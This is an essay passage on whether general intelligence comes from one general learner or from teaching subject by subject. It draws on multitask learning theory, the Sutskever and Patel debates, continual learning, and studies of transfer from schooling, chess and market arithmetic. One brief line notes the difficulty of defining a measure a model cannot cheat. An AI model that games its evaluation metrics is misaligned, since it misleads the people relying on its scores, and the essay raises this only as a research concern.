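| 3 | about 3,433 | 10,300 | 30,300 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |

A representation can also help with tasks the learner hasn't seen. Baxter's guarantee for this requires on the order of $b$ training tasks, here 10,000, with about 101 examples each, or roughly a million examples in total. A new task then needs only about 100. He considered the bound very pessimistic because it covers the worst possible collection of tasks.

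Baxter's own experiment was tiny. The network's input was a row of ten pixels with a block of one to four lit, and it had to learn functions that depended on the block's size but not its position. Only 14 such functions existed. In three runs, the more functions the network learned together, the fewer examples it needed for each. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) describes a more realistic test, in which Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

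All of this assumes that a shared representation exists. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 1995) states this condition, and its experiment met it by design, since none of its functions depended on position. The theorem guarantees only that performance on new examples will be close to performance in training, which may itself be poor if the condition fails. If no single representation suits both mathematics and family quarrels, a joint learner may do badly at both in training and would then do about as badly on new examples.

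The formula also lets us compare a general learner with one specialist per domain. Suppose the hundred tasks are divided into ten domains of ten, and each domain has its own learner, which needs 10,000 examples to learn a representation. Every task then requires 1,100 examples, far fewer than 10,100, so most of the saving comes from sharing *within* domains. One learner for everything reduces the figure to 200, but only if learning a representation for all ten domains takes no more examples than learning one for a single domain. If it takes ten times as many, the general learner also needs 1,100 examples per task and has no advantage. Its advantage therefore depends on how much the domains overlap, which Baxter's theorem doesn't determine.

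### Knowing which tasks to learn from

A learner may also struggle to tell which experience is useful. For example, it might have triage records from thousands of hospitals where the same rule is best. In some hospitals, informative cases are fairly common and the labels fairly reliable, while in others such cases are rare and their labels are little better than chance.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, found that a simple procedure can combine data from several sources almost as well as possible, given a ranking of the sources by closeness to the target task. The best combination may leave some sources out, even though the same rule is best for all of them. Without the ranking, no procedure can guarantee equally good results in general. Their proof of this limit applied only when each source had few examples. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When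 More Data Doesn't Help*, proved that the limit holds however many examples each source has, provided the number of sources is exponentially larger.

These are worst-case results about yes-or-no classification, and they don't show that learning tasks together is useless. They also don't contradict Baxter, who assumed a shared representation instead of a shared best rule. But besides "enough varied experience," a learner may need information about which parts of that experience are relevant, and the data alone may not provide it.

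### Is general intelligence "compact"?

Someone who believes in separate competences can accept nearly everything so far and still deny that general intelligence is one thing. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a tentative essay, calls general intelligence compact if a single efficient method can handle real-world problems without being made up of many narrow methods. The alternative is an ensemble of narrow optimisers, each of which finds good solutions to one kind of problem. We would have reason to expect wide far transfer, where learning in one domain helps in many very different ones, only if general intelligence were compact.

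The essay favours the ensemble, mainly because of how people recognise faces. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the reverse effect. Babies also specialise with age. At six months they distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

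This is good evidence that adult face recognition is a narrow skill, but weaker evidence against a general learner, because the babies' skill starts out broader and narrows through experience. A general learner with limited capacity might narrow in the same way, by devoting that capacity to the faces it sees.

A commenter on the essay proposed a third possibility: a mind might need a special-purpose process for each kind of task but be able to create those processes as needed. The essay's author replied that this was mostly what the ensemble hypothesis had meant. On that reading, the two camps hold similar views, because a general ability produces the separate skills. This version of the general learner also best fits the evidence from ferrets and babies.

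The author still saw an important difference: improving the process that creates skills would help a mind learn new domains faster, but it wouldn't automatically improve the skills the mind already has. A test of transfer could easily miss the faster learning. If the hospital model's triage were only as good after a month of mathematics as before, it might seem that nothing had transferred, even if the model could now learn a new triage procedure from half as many records.

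## The case for one learner taught subject by subject

A mind that creates its own skills still needs material to build them from. A quick learner can't triage patients on her first day in a hospital, and a year of studying bridges probably wouldn't help her much. Some people conclude that one mind can cover every field, but somebody has to teach it each one.

Pei Wang, who designed a reasoning system called NARS, sets out this view clearly in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Programmers write a core that is the same for every subject and never changes. They add sensors and tools, and perhaps some initial memories. A tutor then educates the system by controlling its experience, and afterwards the system explores the world on its own. Wang says that the system's intelligence comes from the core and its capability, meaning what it can do, comes from everything else. A system with an excellent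 core can still end up useless if its lessons are confusing, and better teaching usually can't fix a bad core.

Wang thinks the pupil has to work on the material and organise it, so the teacher needs a plan and some idea of how the pupil will process each lesson. Feigenbaum's group, by contrast, built PUFF roughly by loading facts into memory. Wang thinks good conduct must be taught too, because nobody can design a machine to be friendly to people, although no teacher can fully control what a complicated system experiences.

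Wang separates intelligence from capability by definition, and language models make the two harder to separate. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up a task from text in its prompt without any change to its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) recounts. GPT-3 gained that ability from training on text, not from a programmer, so it had learned a way of learning from experience.

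### What a teacher adds

Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, in *Raising AI* (2014), distinguish the intelligence a system shows now from its potential, the most it could ever show. A newborn baby shows little intelligence but has a great deal of potential. Good teaching helps a system approach its potential faster, and they suggest that a well-taught system could reach a given level with less potential than a neglected one would need.

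A tutor can help a learner by rewarding progress before the task is finished, splitting the task into parts, starting with easier versions, or choosing the situations the learner practises on. A tutor can also demonstrate the task, explain it beforehand, call out instructions, share the work, or move the learner's arm, as a tennis coach does.

Early feedback can make a task much faster to learn. Suppose a task consists of ten choices with four options each. A learner who guesses, and finds out only at the end whether all ten were right, has about one chance in a million of succeeding on each attempt. With a tutor who comments on every choice, the learner needs at most four tries per choice, or 40 in total.

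Bieger and his co-authors illustrated most of the methods with a simple program that kept a table of how good each action seemed in each situation. It had to find a goal on a 15-by-15 grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or do both in sequence. With tutoring, it needed fewer steps to reach perfect performance, and practising the puzzle and the grid separately worked better than starting with the combined task. But their chart contained only positive results, and they said this was not an experimental study. They didn't try explanation, because for this program it would have meant putting nearly correct values into the table, which would have proved nothing.

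Teaching can also go wrong, as when a chess pupil who earns points for capturing pieces passes up a winning move to capture more. Human tutors are also slow compared with a program in a simulated world, which can take thousands of steps a second. Bieger and colleagues therefore suggested that narrow AI systems might teach more general ones. On-policy distillation from specialists now does this in a limited way.

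### Two formulas for general intelligence

In an online debate about general intelligence, one participant put the disagreement into two formulas:

$$\text{general intelligence} = \text{general learning algorithm} + \text{data}$$

$$\text{general intelligence} = \text{learning algorithm} + \text{general data}$$

The view that the algorithm makes intelligence general looks almost the same as the view that the data does, but they lead to different predictions about a new subject. Suppose a hospital receives patients with an illness that nobody has seen before. If the algorithm is responsible, a good learner should work out a decent triage rule from a few cases, whatever it studied earlier. If the data is responsible, the learner will do about as well as its closest earlier experience allows, and it will fail on an illness unlike any other until somebody supplies more cases.

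The two sides also interpret the moon landing differently. People who credit the algorithm see it as proof that a brain that evolved on the African savannah can solve problems far outside its experience, but those who credit the data point out that the people who built the rockets had years of experience with rockets.

The two sides also differ over Baxter's *b*, the amount of data needed to learn what all the tasks have in common. Believers in a general algorithm think evolution or the programmers have already built in most of this shared knowledge. Believers in general data think the learner has to acquire it through experience. Either way, the learner still needs some data particular to each task, an amount Baxter calls *a*, and anyone who wants to teach subject by subject is betting that *a* is large.

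The formulas may describe two stages of one process, since training on general data gave GPT-3 a modest ability to learn from examples. It is harder to say how far that ability extends.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks training in one subject doesn't carry over very far to others. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career.

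Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the 10,000-hour student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This would explain why a model that excels at contests can program poorly elsewhere. He also suspects that developers design new training tasks with published tests in mind, which makes scores rise faster than usefulness.

The 100-hour student presumably had more talent to begin with, and we can infer it from her contest results only because she practiced so little. The story therefore doesn't show that long practice does harm. For models, it matters mainly for measurement, because after enormous amounts of training on contest problems, a model's high contest score is weak evidence of what else it can do.

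Sutskever's stronger claim is that people have a better way of learning. Like the physics argument against evolved modules, it relies on abilities too new for evolution to explain, in this case mathematics and programming. The argument has a gap, because people learn programming with help from teachers, textbooks and programming languages that other people designed for human minds.

People may have a reliable sense of how well they are doing. Sutskever compares it to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well an attempt is likely to turn out before it ends. A teenager learning to drive notices at once that she is driving badly, and she can drive after about ten hours. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until something grades its finished attempt. If Sutskever is right, human pupils supply some of their own feedback, and machines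 need so much teaching partly because they can't. But he thinks a value function would only speed up training, and that poor generalisation is the more basic problem.

He would like to build a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and able but not very knowledgeable, that could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This one learner could take up any subject, but it would still have to study each of them.

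### Patel's dilemma

A week after publishing the interview, Patel made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that artificial general intelligence isn't close if they won't.

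Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was textbook image classification and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Human workers are valuable because they learn such tasks without a special training pipeline.

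Teaching models some subjects in advance would still be useful even if they could learn on the job. Doctors learn on the job, but they go to medical school first. A model that could learn on a ward would be much safer if it arrived knowing some medicine, and training that will be obsolete in three years may pay for itself in two. On-the-job learning would make advance training pointless only for small local skills like the biologist's. Patel himself accepts that it makes sense to teach models to use common tools in advance.

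The other half of the dilemma is more worrying for anyone who expects general intelligence soon. It fails only if the teaching itself produces a better learner, and people have suggested two ways this could happen.

### Could teaching produce a better learner?

One suggestion is to teach models to do AI research and let them discover an efficient way to learn. In December 2025 Patel found this very implausible. People had been looking for one for most of a century, and he doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn would find it. He also argued that companies expecting this plan to succeed had no reason to teach their models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. That is weak evidence, since a company may want to sell something to consultants in the meantime.

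Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defends the suggestion. Today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, but an AI that was superb at AI research would first design a learner that needs few examples.

By November 2026 Patel had largely changed his mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he said that he expected superintelligence by 2030, because AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a program can check. For example, developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He had not concluded that current models learn well, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. He now expected progress in one narrow subject, AI research, to produce the general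 learner.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is in defining a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel answered that progress in pretraining is based on predicting unseen text. His answer is good for pretraining but less convincing for learning on the job. Like the 10,000-hour student, a model that had practised on thousands of video games might master a new one quickly and still be slow to learn a hospital ward's routines.

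There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a November 2026 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. However, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out, METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to train a model on, so faster progress on them doesn't show that anyone is closer to a learner that needs less training.

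Forecasters disagree about how soon AI research might produce such a change. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

The other suggestion is that enough different lessons will produce general skill. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel describes this as the AI companies' main bet. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, hoping that the models will learn to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills within a session. If the bet succeeds, training a model to use Excel will also help it develop these general skills.

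Patel's doubts start from models' slow progress at using computers. Developers can easily check whether a model ordered the right item from a website, yet models had improved much faster at coding. Patel thinks one reason is that developers can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem in identical environments, but Amazon would block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Copies of popular websites may soon solve that problem, but nobody can copy an election, a court case, or the quarrel between the brother and sister at the hospital's front desk.

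The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives a more pessimistic picture of teaching by example. It reports that more than 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and suggesting better answers, and that models can fail again when a corrected prompt is changed slightly. The number of people proves little by itself, since schools employ many more. The repeated failures are a more serious problem, because they mean that a lesson didn't transfer even to a nearly identical question. But newer models may do better on those prompts, and a model can keep failing on a few prompts while still transferring much of what it learns.

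A fair test of the companies' bet would be to train similar models on different numbers of environments and then give each an unfamiliar job. If the models trained on more environments learned the job from fewer examples, Patel's dilemma would be much weaker.

### Learning after release

Learning on the job usually means continual learning, in which a model keeps adding to what it knows without losing what it learned before. Ordinary language models can't do this because their weights stay fixed after release. Simply training them further makes them lose earlier learning, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

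Transformer describes several ways developers get around the problem. They can mix old material with new, leave the main weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, let the model look things up in a database, or give it a longer prompt. These methods work well for facts and small adjustments, but less well for large new skills.

Google researchers have tried changing the network itself. Their Titans design, from December 2024, has a small memory module that updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. A model built this way beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but those tests didn't cover learning new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made the model "forget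 a little bit less".

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that somebody would solve continual learning in a satisfying way during 2026. In June, Patel didn't think so, and compared current models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. Optimists told him that changing the weights might be unnecessary, because a long enough prompt could hold a record of the six months a new employee often needs to become useful. Patel replied that such a record would keep growing with every new user, whereas people compress what they learn, which seems to help them apply it elsewhere. In November he was still arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities.

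*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. Predictive models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and keeping all the old data was often impractical. Continual learning methods predicted better than the alternatives, which included a separate model for each configuration, and reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent. One learner taught in stages therefore beat a set of specialists, but the 25 configurations were versions of the same job rather than domains as different as triage and mathematics.

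A hospital might also have reason to refuse a model that keeps learning, because a triage system would change somewhat in the months after it passed its safety tests. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that tests done before release may no longer be valid for such a model.

### How far the comparison with school goes

School is a reasonable guide to the order of training. Pupils learn from an explanation only if they already know something to connect it to, which is a good reason to pretrain a model broadly before teaching it triage. Cramming for an exam also seems to affect pupils and models similarly.

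The comparison is much less accurate about the amount of data and practice. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

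These figures are a little unfair to models, because a child also learns from seeing and handling things, which the count leaves out, and no person studies as many subjects as a model does. But even if we credit a model with the learning of a thousand people, it has used at least 50 times as much text for each of them as one person takes in.

Sutskever doubts that pretraining has any human equivalent. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows far less, but she seems to understand what she knows more deeply. So lessons that would be enough to teach her may not be enough for a model.

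Models have a great advantage over pupils because developers can copy them. Wang noted that a new system can skip its education by starting with the memory of an educated one. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much teaching as a person, but a million copies then use what it learned. The teaching per copy is a thousandth of what one person needs. This is the best reply to Patel's complaint about wasteful training. It works well for arithmetic or the general principles of triage, but badly for the way one ward labels its samples, because only that ward can use the lesson.

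Copies could also learn different jobs and send their lessons back to a central model, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel. Combining those lessons is harder than copying a model, because lessons from different hospitals may conflict, as they can when models are merged.

The comparison also tends to overlook the possibility that school improves thinking in general, as well as teaching separate subjects. Psychologists have tried to measure this effect. If it exists, teaching subject by subject might be one way to produce a general learner.

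## Whether schooling makes people better at thinking in general

All three positions draw on examples of human learning. Feigenbaum and his colleagues pointed to the chess master who isn't an algebraist, Yudkowsky to humans working out relativity without having evolved to do so, and Sutskever to the bright teenager who could become a doctor but would have to study medicine first. Psychologists have been testing what people carry over from one kind of learning to another for more than a century. Much of the debate is about the general factor of intelligence, g, and whether school raises it.

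### Where the general factor comes from

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, analysed the scores of nearly 1,100 Scots who took ten mental tests at about the age of 70. In four of the tests people had to remember stories, complete visual patterns, scan for symbols at speed, and repeat digits backwards. The scores correlated as follows, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one:

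| | Stories | Patterns | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.33 | | |
| Symbols | 0.33 | 0.45 | |
| Digits backwards | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Every figure is positive, although the tests don't look much alike. A single factor can summarise them. Give each test a weight $\lambda$ for how closely it follows the factor, and the correlation between any two tests should be roughly the product of their weights:

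$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Weights of 0.5 for stories, 0.7 for patterns, 0.65 for symbols and 0.55 for digits predict all six correlations to within 0.03. The predicted correlation between stories and patterns, for example, is 0.35. The summary is less accurate with more tests. For all ten, Ritchie and colleagues had to add five links between particular pairs, mostly pairs with similar content. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020) say in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* that the factor accounts for about half of the variation in any one kind of ability.

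None of this shows that the brain has a part that does general thinking. Hanson's 100 independent modules would produce the table's average correlation of about 0.36 if each test drew on a random 36 of them. Similar correlations could also arise if abilities strengthened each other, as in van der Maas's model, or if some children had better food and more books at home.

Psychologists compute g from differences between people, so a general-purpose learning mechanism that everyone had to the same degree would add nothing to it, even if g had a single cause. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about what separates people from chimpanzees whether or not people's test scores have a general factor. The same caution applies to a general factor in the scores of AI models.

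### The idea that hard subjects train the mind

Teachers long defended Latin and geometry by arguing that hard subjects train the mind, even if pupils never use them later. In 1901, the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that challenged this idea. They had people practise a narrow skill, such as judging the areas of rectangles, and then tested them on a similar one, such as judging the areas of other shapes. Only part of the improvement carried over to the second task.

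Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task transfers to another to the extent that the two have elements in common. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) still defends this theory. It implies that studying Latin should help students with English words that come from Latin, but gives no reason to expect them to get better at geometry.

The theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to count common elements before an experiment, and a defender can explain almost any transfer afterwards by pointing to some shared element. But it does predict that transfer will fade as tasks become less alike, whereas the muscle theory predicts that a hard subject will help with nearly everything. Charles Spearman, who introduced the general factor (g), also doubted that school trains the whole mind. Ritchie and colleagues quote his view that education strongly affects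 specific abilities but normally has little if any effect on g.

### What a year of school adds to test scores

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but that might only be because clever children stay at school longer. Researchers can't randomly assign children to leave school early, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies that had tried to isolate the effect of schooling in one of three other ways.

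Some studies used birthday cutoffs for school entry. Two children born a few weeks apart are almost the same age, but if the cutoff falls between their birthdays, one has had a year more of school. Others used changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different districts, so similar boys got different amounts of schooling. On average, each additional year added about 3.7 points to their IQ scores when the army tested them at about 19. The remaining studies followed people who had taken a test when young and checked whether those who then stayed in education longer did better later than their early scores predicted.

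Ritchie and Tucker-Drob gathered 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering 615,812 people. An extra year of education went with a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, on a scale where about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) gives their averages for each kind of study:

| Kind of study | People | Average age at the later test | Points per year |
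|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday cutoffs | 107,204 | 10 | 5.23 |
| Changes in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.06 |
| Allowing for an earlier test | 51,645 | 63 | 1.20 |

The largest figure comes from children who were still at school, and 38 of the 86 estimates behind it were for tests of things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. An additional year of lessons should improve scores on those tests, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks that schooling improves thinking in general.

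The smallest figure has a different problem, which is that no test measures ability perfectly. Two girls might both score 105 at age 11, though one had a cold that day and would normally have scored 110. The girl with the cold is more likely to go to university, and more likely to score well at age 60 whether she goes or not. A study that treats the girls as equally able at 11 will attribute some of her later lead to university. *A formal model* finds a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for this kind of error, and questions whether there is any effect at all.

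The evidence from changes in the law is the hardest to explain away, and it puts the gain at about two IQ points per year of schooling. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, a genetic study, finds a similar gain of 0.16 of a standard deviation per year, or about 2.4 points. It uses genetic variants associated with longer schooling, which people inherit more or less at random. It also finds that higher intelligence leads to longer schooling. The method can go wrong if the variants affect test scores by some route other than schooling, but two such different methods would be unlikely to produce such similar estimates by mistake.

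### Whether the gain goes through g

A total score can rise because only one part of it rises. If schools taught only the meanings of words, pupils would do better on the vocabulary section of an intelligence test, and their IQs would go up without any improvement in their thinking.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary studied a group of Scots whose scores can be examined test by test as well as in total. In 1947 a national survey tested 70,805 Scottish children at about age 11. Between 2004 and 2007 researchers followed up 1,091 people from that generation, most of whom had taken the original test. They took the ten tests at an average age of 69 and a half, and one of the ten was the paper most of them had sat as children. On average, they had spent 10.7 years in full-time education.

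Ritchie and colleagues compared three accounts of how education might be linked to the later scores. In simplified form, all three fit into two equations:

$$\text{score}_i = \lambda_i g + \beta_i E + \text{error}_i \qquad\qquad g = \gamma I + \alpha E + \text{error}$$

Here $E$ is years of education, $I$ is the score at age 11, $\alpha$ is the link from education to the general factor, g, and $\beta_i$ is a direct link from education to test $i$. In Model A, education is linked to test scores only through g, so every $\beta_i$ is zero. Model B includes both kinds of link. In Model C, $\alpha$ is zero, so education is linked only to particular tests.

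The comparison works because a gain that goes through g has to raise each test score in proportion to that test's weight on g. With the rough weights from earlier, if education raised g by a tenth of a standard deviation, scores would rise by 0.07 for patterns, 0.055 for repeating digits backwards and 0.05 for stories. The Scots' scores didn't fit those proportions. In the version of Model C that Ritchie and colleagues settled on, education had its strongest link with remembering stories, and they didn't need to include a link with repeating digits backwards.

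Model C fitted best. Ritchie and colleagues compared the models using a standard measure, the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for every link it adds; lower scores are better. Model A scored 53,515, Model B 53,506 and Model C 53,496. Those gaps are clear by the usual standards, and Model C still fitted best when they changed various details of the analysis. But all three models fitted the data reasonably well, so Model A is only a somewhat worse description of the Scots.

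This result warrants caution. Sixty years passed between the two rounds of testing, and a general benefit of school might have faded by age 70. The Scots took only one test as children, so nobody could measure how their g had changed. Their score at 11 already included any benefit from learning to read and count before then. The follow-up group was also brighter than the average Scot and varied less in ability, which probably makes the links look weaker than they are.

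Model C kept direct links between schooling and seven of the ten tests, a breadth that people also tend to miss when they cite the study as proof that school teaches only narrow skills. Two of the seven tests involve copying patterns with coloured blocks and completing abstract designs, which few schools teach. If school improves seven abilities out of ten, including some it rarely teaches, its effects are fairly broad even though they don't come from raising g.

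### Chess, music and memory training

If hard mental work strengthens the mind in general, a good course of chess or violin lessons should do so. Chess players do score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests. But clever people may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it, so Sala and Gobet looked at experiments in which some children got the training and others didn't.

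The researchers' first results were mildly encouraging. Chess instruction raised children's cognitive and school test scores by 0.34 of a standard deviation, music by 0.16, and training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, by 0.12. The gains shrank when the researchers looked at what the children in the comparison groups had been doing.

Suppose a school starts a chess club for one class and does nothing for the class next door. The chess players get a new activity, an enthusiastic adult, and very likely the idea that they are supposed to be getting cleverer. Any of these might make them try harder on the next test. An active control group does something else new and absorbing, such as dancing, so that it shares the excitement without the chess.

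Music training had an effect of 0.25 of a standard deviation when compared with children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 when compared with active control groups. The effect of working-memory training fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess experiment had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Excitement can't explain everything, though. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 whichever control group Sala and Gobet used, so this near transfer seems to be real.

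In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) later pooled 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, adding video games and games that involve exercise. The average effect on abilities unlike those trained was 0.12 before corrections. When they kept only studies with active control groups and corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the average effect was 0.00.

Au and co-authors disagree, because they compared the two kinds of control group and found no meaningful difference between them. Gobet and Sala reply that Au's team mixed near transfer with far transfer and counted some studies more than once. The complaint about mixing seems right, because nobody expects the control group to matter much for near transfer. Cooper's meta-analysis of 21 studies also found that music still had an effect of 0.21 against active control groups. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music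 training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) covered more studies, 54 in all, with 6,984 children. Gobet and Sala's corrected estimate for music is slightly below zero.

Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer doesn't exist, which goes further than their evidence. Half of the music courses in the 2020 collection lasted 30 hours or less. A year at school lasts many hundreds of hours, covers several subjects, and builds on the year before. The experiments are a strong reason not to expect a chess club to make children cleverer, but a weaker reason to think that ten years of varied education couldn't. Courses that teach methods of reasoning directly, such as statistics, are a separate case.

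### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Transfer can fail even within a single subject. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. They sent people posing as customers to the stalls. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and hand over a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out the price of each item, add 16 and 21, and subtract 37 from 200.

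In Kolkata, at least 95 percent of the children calculated each sale correctly by their second try, mostly in their heads. The customers, who were part of the study, then told the children who they were and gave them a school test. Only 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on paper, although most had stayed in school long enough to have been taught how.

Children at nearby schools who had never sold anything did better on written arithmetic but struggled with market sums. In Delhi, 56 percent of them could do the written division, compared with 15 percent of the market children. But in a pretend market, with paper and as much time as they liked, only about 60 percent could work out a sale. Many turned multiplication into long columns of addition or tally marks, whereas a market child might work out 11 × 43 by doing 10 × 43 and adding another 43.

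The researchers also wrote a word problem about a boy who goes shopping with 200 rupees, a situation that should be familiar to both groups. Without paper, 36 percent of the market children and 1 percent of the schoolchildren solved it on the first attempt. Paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference where the researchers tried it. Encouragement made market children less stressed but no more accurate on abstract sums.

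Children were not randomly assigned to work at market stalls, so the two groups differed in more than their experience of markets. The most informative comparison is therefore among the children who worked in markets. Those still in school did almost twice as well on abstract sums as those who had left, but no better on the shopping problem.

The paper's title suggests a cleaner break than the figures show. When the researchers changed the sale a little at a time in Delhi, performance fell gradually. By their second try, 96 percent of market children could price their own goods and 88 percent could do so at a new price. With two items the figure was 69 percent, and with unfamiliar units 61 percent. Some of that decline comes from the extra steps, but it is roughly what Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

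Many psychologists think that teachers can encourage transfer by reviewing what pupils already know, having them explain their reasoning, and comparing problems that look different but work in the same way. Jerrim, Lopez-Agudo and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching for near transfer*, tested this with data on 280,000 pupils aged nine or ten in 47 countries. The pupils took an international mathematics test that included some questions outside their country's curriculum. Those whose teachers reported using these methods did no better on such questions. Teachers may not describe their own lessons accurately, and the methods have done better in laboratory experiments, but the result is some evidence that better teaching won't easily produce transfer.

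### Evidence for wider effects

Lövdén and colleagues reviewed the research on education and ageing and concluded that education improves cognitive ability, and that the benefit appears by early adulthood and lasts into old age. People with more schooling still lose ability at about the same rate as everyone else, but they start from a higher level.

The review doesn't overturn the Scottish result. The review and the 2018 meta-analysis share an author, Elliot Tucker-Drob, and much of their evidence. A wide gain in test scores also fits Model C, if school improves many abilities separately. But Lövdén and colleagues suggest that abilities probably help one another to develop, which the three Scottish models leave out. For example, a child who reads well at eight gets more out of later books, and so out of history and science lessons.

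Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools to give pupils either all three years of a reading programme built around science and social studies or only its final year. The pupils with three years of the programme read better, and 14 months after it ended they also did better at mathematics. Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading explains about half of the gain in mathematics.

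One sample question from the mathematics tests says that a cafeteria manager ordered 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which was 879 more than on Thursday, and asks for Thursday's order. The subtraction is easy, but a careless reader will add the numbers. Reading and this sort of mathematics therefore obviously share an element, so Thorndike and Woodworth could have accepted the result. The result is still encouraging for teaching subject by subject, because nearly every school subject involves reading. The other half of the gain has no clear explanation yet.

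The best way to reconcile these findings is probably that school has broad effects because it teaches many skills over many years, including a few, such as reading, that are useful almost everywhere. Chess shares fewer elements with the rest of life. On this account, no single hard subject trains the mind in general, but a long and varied education can still make people better at many things.

### What carries over to machines

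A child who joins a chess club has already spent years looking, talking and handling things. Adding thirty hours of chess is more like briefly post-training an AI model than pretraining it. None of these experiments gave one group of children a broad upbringing and another a narrow one, which would be unethical. So the failure of chess lessons to make children cleverer doesn't rule out that broad training from the start could produce a general ability.

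These studies could also have missed faster learning, because they rarely measured how quickly people picked up the next skill. Banerjee and colleagues offered children hints, which didn't help, but they didn't test whether the market children would learn division faster than other children if taught it for a month.

Far transfer looks rare, as people who argue for a separate competence in each domain would expect. But the Indian children's skills didn't transfer well between market and school even within arithmetic, so a subject may be the wrong unit for dividing up skills. Similarly, a model trained on written triage cases may not be able to triage patients in a crowded waiting room.

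Human distances between tasks may not apply to language models either. A model receives arithmetic, law and family quarrels all as text, so it may pick up common elements that a person would miss, or miss ones that a person finds obvious. This is much easier to test in models than in children. Engineers can make two identical copies of a model, train one on mathematics and the other for just as long on something else, and compare them on tasks outside mathematics. The second copy serves as something like an active control group, which is needed because extra training of any kind might teach a model to follow instructions or lay out its answers better.

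## Whether training a model in one domain improves it in others

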